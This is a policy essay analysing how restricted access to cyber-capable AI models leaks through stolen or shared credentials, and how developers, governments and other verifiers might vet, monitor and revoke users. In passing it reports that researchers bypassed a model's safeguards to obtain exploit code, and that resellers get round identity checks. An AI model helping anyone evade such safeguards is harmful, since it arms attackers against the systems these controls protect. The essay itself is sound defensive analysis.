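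The malicious share stays small because attackers were rare to begin with. We can use Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, to separate that rarity from the strength of the credential as evidence. Before anyone checks credentials, the odds that a person is legitimate are 99 to 1. If 90% of legitimate users and 5% of attackers have access, a credential multiplies those odds by 18 (90 divided by 5), but by only 1.8 if 50% of attackers have access.

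If 90% of attackers had access, the credential would not change the odds that a user was malicious. Malicious users would make up 1% of those with access, the same share as among everyone who wanted it. The programme could therefore fail completely to separate malicious users from legitimate ones even though 99% of its users were honest.

An audit might not reveal whether five attackers have access or 50. Suppose the developer investigates 100 users at random and recognises every attacker among them. It would find none 95% of the time if there were five attackers, and 57% of the time if there were 50. It would need to investigate more than 500 users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Even that is optimistic, because the developer would presumably draw its sample from the list of approved users, which doesn't include people using leaked credentials.

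A provider can't tell what share of attackers it catches by counting the ones it has caught. According to the password company Passwork, Anthropic gave Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, records of 793 threat actors that Anthropic's safeguards team flagged between March 2025 and February 2026. Those could be nearly all the attackers using Anthropic's models, or one in ten.

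### How long does a leaked credential keep working?

Evidence about ordinary keys suggests that 30 days is optimistic unless the developer enforces it. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Verizon found a median of 94 days to deal with secrets (the passwords and keys that software uses) leaked on GitHub. If T were 94 days, U would be about 258.

But the formula needs the average, and a few credentials that nobody revokes can make the average much longer than the median. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) followed leaked secrets that still worked in 2022. Nearly 70% of them worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. For secrets from 2025, GitGuardian put the share at 77%. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in making the problem look bad. But it gives a believable explanation, which is that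 teams don't replace a key because they are afraid of breaking whatever depends on it.

If a developer and its customers revoke 90% of leaked credentials within a week but miss the other 10% for three years, the average time to revocation is 116 days. U is then about 317, nearly four times its value if they revoked every leaked credential in 30 days.

Defense Access avoids many of these forgotten keys because its keys last seven days at most. But T can exceed seven days, because a thief with an administrator's login can create a new key whenever the old one expires. Creating keys is also routine, so one more might not attract attention. OpenAI tells customers in its troubleshooting guide to create or refresh a project's key after an administrator changes the project's Daybreak settings.

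Ending the use of API keys wouldn't necessarily stop this thief. With enough administrative rights, he could presumably register his own identity provider and use it to authenticate his software. He would keep his access until someone noticed him and removed him from the account.

### How many people use each one?

The best evidence on sharing comes from ordinary accounts. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared subscriptions to AI services, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people. Of those interviewed, 25 said two or three people used the account, and the most anyone reported was ten. So 20 users per credential is more than a typical group of friends would have, though probably far fewer than a reseller would supply. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities and excluded people who didn't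 share, so the survey can't show how common sharing is.

Three interviewees couldn't say exactly how many people used the account. In some groups the owner didn't use it at all, and such an owner is unlikely to notice a stranger's conversations. But people who share an account can often read each other's chats, and Song and colleagues found that they changed what they did because of this. An attacker would have good reason to avoid an account where other users could read the attacker's chats.

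Resellers may give fewer people access to a model than their customer numbers suggest, because some customers never get the model they pay for. *KBF* (2026) tests for this by asking a service for obscure numerical facts that the genuine model reliably recalls and checking whether the answers match. In controlled tests, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a seller, with no false alarms. It also found that seven of 28 real resale endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) didn't match the models they advertised, with the mismatches concentrated among premium Claude models. If sellers cheat most on expensive models, they probably cheat even more often on restricted ones.

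### Leaks come in batches, and attackers differ

The formula spreads leaks evenly over the year, but thieves often take many credentials at once. In another GitGuardian analysis, reported by SC Media, about 30% of compromised machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. In a September 2026 case, a financially motivated attacker used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026)).

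An average of 50 leaks a year could mean about one a week, or a single theft of 500 credentials every ten years. With the single theft, the developer might see nothing wrong for years, and then 10,000 people could have access at once. Revocation would probably be slower too. A developer can cancel one suspicious credential without much thought, but cancelling 500 would interrupt many security teams, some of them while they were responding to a break-in.

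The formula also counts every unauthorised user equally. Suppose one in 500 could do serious damage. With 50 leaks a year and 20 users per leak, 1,000 people get access during the year, and two of them are dangerous. That number is the same whether revocation takes 30 days or seven, as long as the seller can find 20 customers in a week. Faster revocation shortens each person's access, which seriously hinders someone who wants daily help with code, but an attacker who needs one exploit might finish in an afternoon.

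A capable attacker is also unlikely to wait for a random leak. He can choose an approved organisation with poor security and keep attacking it until he gets in, so the average leak rate is of very little use for estimating his chances.

### What each control changes

Capping the number of users per organisation reduces N. If 133 organisations each gave 75 people access, there would be about 10,000 credentials. A cap of 25 would reduce that to about 3,300, and U would fall by two thirds. A cap also limits how many credentials one break-in can expose. These effects can't be checked against public data, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published leak rates with and without a cap. A cap could also increase leakage if, for example, a team of 100 people started sharing 75 logins. Defense Access, Anthropic's easiest tier to enter, has no default cap, so N is probably largest in the tier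 with the lightest checks.

Stronger logins reduce r. When an individual Daybreak member sets up the required account protection, OpenAI turns off password login, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. Passwords collected by malware then no longer give access to the account. OpenAI also signs the member out of every device during setup, which should end any session already stolen.

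Monitoring mainly reduces T, because the developer or customer can't revoke a credential before noticing that it has leaked. There seems to be no published study of how well anyone can detect shared accounts for language models. The nearest recent evidence comes from the video game League of Legends, where Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, looked for accounts that had changed hands. They summarised each player's style in 12 measurements, such as choice of characters and how often the player joined fights, then compared the latest five matches with the previous 20.

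The method flagged 15 of 100 ordinary accounts and eight of ten test accounts. Nobody had shared the test accounts. Their owners had deliberately changed how they played, so a real borrower might be easier or harder to spot. Lee and Kim warn that the method works poorly for long-term sharing because the borrower's matches gradually become part of the account's normal record.

A detector that caught 80% of leaked credentials and wrongly flagged 15% of the others would still produce mostly false alarms. If a developer applied it to 10,000 credentials, 50 of which had leaked, it would flag 40 of the leaked credentials and about 1,490 honest users. Only about one alert in 38 would be right. The alerts could still help the developer decide whom to review first, but suspending everyone flagged would disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

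An approved organisation's behaviour may be easier to model than a gamer's, at least when it runs the same script every night. A penetration tester works on something different every month, so a thief's use of the tester's credential could be much harder to detect.

Another kind of monitoring starts from an attack that somebody has already noticed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace a misbehaving AI agent by planting a marker in something the agent reads. The model developer then looks for the marker in the sessions that were active at that moment. The search takes little compute because the time window is narrow. A second version uses a small classifier to look for a planted meaning instead of exact words. This could identify a leaked credential within hours, but only after the agent has reached a target that is watching for it. The trace also leads to the account, which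 belongs to the victim if the credential was stolen.

Reporting duties reduce T if customers notice leaks and admit to them. OpenAI's general services agreement of May 2025 requires a customer that "becomes aware" of unauthorised access to notify the company promptly. A version approved for US government buyers in April uses the same wording (OpenAI, 2026). The duty in an older version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) applied as soon as a customer believed its account had been compromised, which should produce earlier reports. But a contract can't make a customer notice a leak, especially if the thief keeps the bill small. No published figures show how often customers comply.

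Expiry reduces T for a thief who has only a copied key or token, but it does little against someone who can create new ones. Expiry could also help with mistaken approvals if the approvals themselves expired. If the developer reviewed every member again after six months and always caught the impostors, the number of attackers approved by mistake would fall from five to about two or three, though every honest member would have to go through the review too.

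Revocation reduces T directly, and it works best when the developer doesn't have to wait for the customer to report a theft. Around the start of September, Anthropic logged some Claude users out and removed their stored payment methods after criminals had stolen their logins with malware and tried to use them (Fame Systems' *Anthropic Logs Out Claude Users After Infostealer Theft as a Precaution* (2026)). The evidence comes from users' descriptions of Anthropic's emails. It shows that Anthropic can find stolen logins and end sessions without a complaint from each customer, but not how long the thieves had access first.

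For trusted access, the developer also has to revoke the access the thief is using. Cancelling the hospital's key won't remove a thief who has the administrator's login, and ending the administrator's session won't help if the thief can log in again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an organisation's approval if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawing approval would stop the thief, but it would also cut off the hospital's security team while it had a break-in to investigate.

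### Does a barrier only set a price?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. Uren reports that sellers of Claude in China have found ways past phone, payment and identity checks. The sceptic could argue that each new barrier therefore only raises the price of access, which anyone with enough money can still buy.

This is largely true, but a price can still keep many people out. Wybitul's case for access controls requires checks strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", not all of them. The checks can also be cheap for the developer. Wybitul puts established identity services at under $2 per user, so checking 10,000 people would cost less than $20,000, not counting the applicants' time.

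Suppose a stolen approved credential costs $5,000, and 80 of 100 attackers give up because they expect to earn less than that from using it. The price would do little to deter an intelligence service, for example. The 20 attackers who still pay expect to gain the most and are probably the most dangerous, so the harm falls by less than 80%.

Revocation determines how long a buyer can use a $5,000 credential. One that works for a year costs him about $14 a day, while one that works for seven days costs about $714 a day, or $260,000 for a year of continuous access. This should deter someone who wants to run attacks all year, but it won't affect an attacker who needs one afternoon, because he pays $5,000 either way.

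A government could go further and block everyone's access. According to Uren, US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have prevented distillation, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using the models. The government had lifted the controls by the end of June 2026. Such a rule denies access to hospitals as well as attackers, so there is no separation between them to measure.

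### Do open-weight models make leakage matter less?

A leaked credential helps an attacker only if it lets him do more than he could with the tools he already has. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, open-weight models completed more than half of the risky requests with checkable results, so stealing the hospital's credential would add little for those tasks. It might help a lot with the tasks the open-weight models failed, and with finding undiscovered flaws, a task the benchmark didn't include.

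As open-weight models improve, the gap between them and any given restricted model shrinks, and eventually the restricted model's credentials won't be worth stealing. This is a good argument against restricting a model forever, but a weaker one against restricting it now, because defenders can use the time until then. Anthropic says the benefit of its limited release of Mythos Preview was that defenders had "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

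In June, Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reported that Anthropic expected other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The window closes when someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download, or one with safeguards that are easy to get around. A comparable model at another company wouldn't necessarily close it, since that company could restrict its model too.

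The delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and the people running the software install it. If defenders halve the number of exploitable flaws every three months, an attacker who gets a capable model six months late will find a quarter as many as he would have found on the first day.

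For the same reason, early leaks are the worst. If a restricted model is nine months ahead of anything an attacker could download, a credential that leaks on the first day gives him a nine-month advantage, while one that leaks in the eighth month gives him about one month. The Discord group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A yearly leak rate doesn't reflect this difference in harm, so a developer has good reason to keep N small and watch most closely in the first weeks after a release, then admit more people as the advantage shrinks. The same applies to each new restricted model, even if open-weight models have caught up with the last one.

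## Should the model developer be the one that verifies?

The number of attackers a programme lets in depends partly on who checks the applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of this work themselves and use Persona to check documents, but other parties could do it. Under Carter and Butchello's shared platforms, an independent body would do the checking, at least in biology. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check any customer who rents enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government a part in choosing who gets early access to such models.

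| Verifier | What it can check that the others mostly can't | Conflict of interest or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether a customer's requests match the purpose it declared | Earns money from customers it approves, and sells products that compete with theirs |
| Government | Immigration status, criminal investigations, links to foreign intelligence services | Has political and military interests, and can keep its reasons secret |
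| Professional body | Skill as other testers judge it, and complaints from clients | Lives on its members' fees, and may not reach freelancers or poorer countries |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the computers that run an open-weight model | Loses customers if it is strict, and may make rival models |

None of the four knows everything that matters about an applicant, so dividing the work makes sense. The developer has to make the final decision, at least for models on its own servers, because it can cut off a stolen credential without asking anyone. But it can get the facts about an applicant from whoever knows them best, as Anthropic already does when it accepts an accreditation from CREST.

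The developer's choice of whom to admit is harder to defend than its monitoring. In April 2026, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the main US cyber defence agency, couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview, although other agencies were using it. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants to OpenAI's programme were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. CISA may just have been slow to ask for access. Still, two private companies were choosing which public agencies got the strongest defensive tools.

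### What the US government does now

The clearest case of government involvement is Specialized Access, the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says it reviews every organisation that applies "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Members of Project Glasswing moving to this tier don't need a new approval for current models. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, what it looks at, or whether it can veto an applicant.

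The government could add a lot to such a review. Anthropic can confirm that a company exists and that its testers hold certificates, but an intelligence agency might know that the company is a front. A regulator could also confirm that the applicant runs the power station it wants to test.

But to get this tier, a power company in Brazil would need a review involving a foreign government, and might have to describe its weakest systems. Some US agencies also break into foreign systems, so they don't always want every flaw fixed.

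The June executive order extends beyond one tier. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies through classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. It rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

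People disagree about how voluntary this is in practice. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

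The release of GPT-5.6 in late June fits either account. OpenAI at first limited the model to a few partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) described the same partners as approved by the government. Sharing a list with officials involves them much less than asking their permission. But OpenAI wrote those words two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

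### The order that shut down two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It did not order a shutdown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and that they also cover organisations incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the restriction also applied to the company's own foreign employees.

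Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone and explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic couldn't have fixed this quickly by asking for passports. A French passport doesn't show whether its holder lives lawfully in the United States, and so whether the order covers her. Anthropic also had no direct relationship with many of its models' users. It might have known the hospital as a customer but not known the analyst's citizenship. The hospital would have known more, because American employers have to check that new staff are allowed to work in the country. Given a few weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have asked employers to certify their users, but users of a subscription scanner or a coding assistant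 would still have been several steps removed from Anthropic.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

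In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The second letter solved the verification problem by disregarding nationality for the organisations on the list, so a foreign analyst at one of them could use Mythos. The government had resorted to vetting employers and letting them vouch for their staff, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

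In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse. Spencer Fane quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

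The order's legality is doubtful. Commerce regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for a particular deal, usually for chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the software itself isn't transferred. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to treat the answer to a prompt as a release of the model's technology.

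Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories distill models, as Anthropic itself has complained. That would be a reason to restrict large-scale users, but it would hardly explain why an analyst in Toronto should lose access overnight.

The case is good evidence that a government can cut off access quickly, but it shows very little about how well one can verify users. Commerce made access depend on a fact that the state records and the developer doesn't, but provided no way to look it up. The case also illustrates the conflict of interest. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but Anthropic's customers couldn't rule it out because the letter was secret and gave no technical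 reasons.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but argued that this order didn't meet that standard. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

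### Cloud companies and the proposals to make them check

A cloud company can check people who download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers, because it knows who pays for the computers. No model developer can reach these users, who have no account with the model's maker.

Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to check the identities of customers training very large models, keep records and report suspicious cases to the government, as banks do. The checks would have applied only above a high threshold of computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month, adopted part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to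 make sure their foreign resellers did the same checks.

Commerce hadn't made the rule final when Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rested instead on an order Trump had signed in 2021. In May 2025, the new administration said it would rescind a separate regulation from Biden's last days in office that would have put export controls on the weights of advanced models. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate the use of controlled technology over the internet, but Congress still hadn't passed it when Mayer Brown wrote about it at the end of June 2026. The firm pointed out that such a bill would hardly be needed if Commerce already had the power it had just used against Anthropic.

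These proposals would do little about stolen approvals in any case. A cloud provider can't miss the training of an advanced model, which takes thousands of chips for weeks, but asking an existing model for an exploit takes a few minutes of computing and looks like any other small job.

The 2024 proposal's treatment of resellers is more relevant, because it would have extended verification to the reseller's customers. Current proposals, such as the sanctions that CNAS recommends, concentrate on relay operators. Sanctions would make it harder for a relay to pay for accounts and servers, but they wouldn't identify its customers. A duty to verify customers is meant to identify them, although a relay that already forges documents for its own accounts is unlikely to check its customers' documents honestly.

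Cloud providers have their own interests too. Amazon sells access to Claude, has invested in Anthropic, and makes competing models. Its researchers also wrote the report that led to the June order. They may well have been right to raise the problem, but if Amazon also decided who was fit to use Claude, a firm it turned away could reasonably wonder which of those roles had influenced the decision.

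### What happens when a verifier fails?

If a tester goes beyond the agreed targets, the client could report him to his professional body, which could expel him. Anthropic would never learn of the breach if he hadn't used Claude on that job. But a body that depends on members' fees has a reason to be lenient with them, so a developer that relies on its verification needs a way to stop doing so.

Web browsers have had this problem for decades. When the hospital's analyst visits her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who controls the address. The browser comes with a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate from any of them.

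In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it didn't tell the public and it missed the Google certificate. Somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which could expose their email. The deception became public in late August because Google's browser, Chrome, had its own record of Google's genuine keys and warned an Iranian user, who posted about it. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false certificate, nearly all of them in Iran.

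Within days, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft began to release updates that made their browsers reject DigiNotar's certificates. This also affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its websites. The government took over the company's operations and had to replace the certificates in a hurry, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government time. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

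A model developer that accepted credentials from several professional bodies could, like the browser makers, drop a body that had been careless or had hidden a break-in. That threat would give every body a reason to be strict. If the developer does all the verifying itself, nobody can drop it. When OpenAI found the fault in its own checks, it alone decided whom to remove and how much to explain.

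The comparison fails on detection, because a false approval is harder to spot than a false certificate. A certificate covers only who controls a web address, so the address's owner can recognise a false one. Authorities now enter certificates in public logs so that owners can check them. An approval covers something much vaguer, whether a person is fit to use a dangerous tool, and there is no equivalent of Google to notice when it is wrong. A public log of approved testers would also show thieves whose credentials to steal.

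Replacing the credentials would be slower as well. A website can get a new certificate within minutes, because software can check who controls an address. A tester whose accreditation body had lost its standing might wait weeks for another to review her, leaving her clients' systems untested. A developer might therefore hesitate to drop a large accreditation body. Browser makers faced the same pressure with DigiNotar, but only for days.

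### Screening buyers of synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because they worry about what a customer who seems honest will do with the product. Under US government guidance first issued in 2010, they should compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. If someone orders part of a dangerous virus, the company should ask further questions about the buyer's institution and the intended use.

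Some orders come through distributors, which buy DNA from the maker and sell it on. A distributor can be legitimate while its customer isn't. In its 2023 revision of the guidance, the government therefore covered distributors as well as makers, and asked sellers to consider who will use the DNA as well as who is buying it. A distributor is much like the firm that builds a scanner on Claude, but Anthropic tries to make the scanner safe for customers it hasn't vetted, whereas a DNA distributor can't sell part of a virus in a form that only honest laboratories can use.

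Screening is uneven even when DNA synthesis companies sell directly to customers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The screening guidance is voluntary, and a company that questions its customers closely may lose orders to competitors that don't. Model developers that verify users may likewise lose them to open-weight models, which people can use without being verified.

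DNA companies also have advantages that a model developer lacks. They ship a physical product to an address days after the order, so an employee has time to telephone the laboratory. They can also compare the order with a list of sequences that are dangerous in anybody's hands, which lets them reserve their hardest questions for a small number of orders. A model has to answer in seconds, thousands of times a night. Far more ordinary work looks suspicious in cybersecurity than in DNA synthesis, because the same exploit is harmless or criminal depending on whose server it is for.

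### Who is shut out?

Any verifier that relies on documents favours people who have them. Anthropic would offer only Defense Access to a researcher in Lagos who had reported serious flaws for ten years but didn't belong to an accredited firm. Moving the decision to a professional body would help her only if one operated where she lives and charged a fee she could afford.

Developers can reply that the lower tiers require little more than an identity document, and that people without approval still get some of the benefit from products such as patching tools. This is a good answer for a hospital that wants its software fixed, but a poor one for a tester competing with firms that can have a model write exploits.

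Another objection is privacy, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and criminals can use copies of identity documents for years. Government verification could make this worse by giving the state a list of people who look for software flaws, including some who look for flaws in its own systems. Developers can limit the damage by leaving the images with Persona, as Anthropic does, and a portable credential would let an applicant show her passport to only one issuer. Both measures reduce the number of copies but still leave a central store.

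The objection about market power is the strongest, because the developers compete with companies they approve. Anthropic moved its own scanner, Claude Security, to Mythos 5 on 21 August 2026, while selected partners were still building the model into their products. In early October, other companies still couldn't apply to sell products that use it. So Anthropic's scanner led most competitors that wanted the same model by at least several weeks.

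An innocent explanation is that Anthropic can control its own product much more easily than someone else's. There is no evidence that it has rejected a firm for being a rival, but a rejected firm couldn't tell whether that was the reason. If the criteria were published, a firm that met them and was still rejected could cite them to challenge the decision. OpenAI's partner programme has no published criteria, which makes a suspicion of favouritism harder to answer.

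Letting the government choose wouldn't necessarily be fairer. The administration finished its framework for advanced models in August but didn't release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Fortune (2026) noted that the public couldn't see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners either. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

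John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, made a similar complaint about the June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos. "No one knows how these companies are picked," he said in a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. A government can defend keeping a test of hacking ability secret, because developers could use a published test to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners, which could be as ordinary as running a hospital or a water supply.

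### Is there any right of appeal?

Applicants have very little recourse against a decision. OpenAI ruled out appeals in August. Anthropic lets people reapply, but its October rules describe no appeal against a decision on the programme itself. They also let Anthropic "review, narrow, or withdraw" an approval, with no promise of notice or reasons. An individual in the European Union may have another way to challenge a decision, because data protection law there gives people a right to human review of some important decisions that software makes alone. That right wouldn't help a company or anyone a human reviewer had turned down.

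The government's decisions are no easier to challenge. The June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter of 30 June provided for no notice, hearing or appeal if he brought the controls back. A customer can still argue that the government exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so even this quick lawsuit could have shortened them by a week at most.

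A developer's one decent argument against appeals is that explaining a refusal teaches a criminal what to change. An outside reviewer could avoid this by reading the developer's reasons and the applicant's evidence without showing either side what the other submitted. Anthropic, OpenAI and the professional bodies could share the cost, and the reviewer could publish how many refusals it overturned. The reviewer would need security staff who don't work for the applicant's competitors, and the developer would have to agree in advance to follow its decisions except in an emergency.
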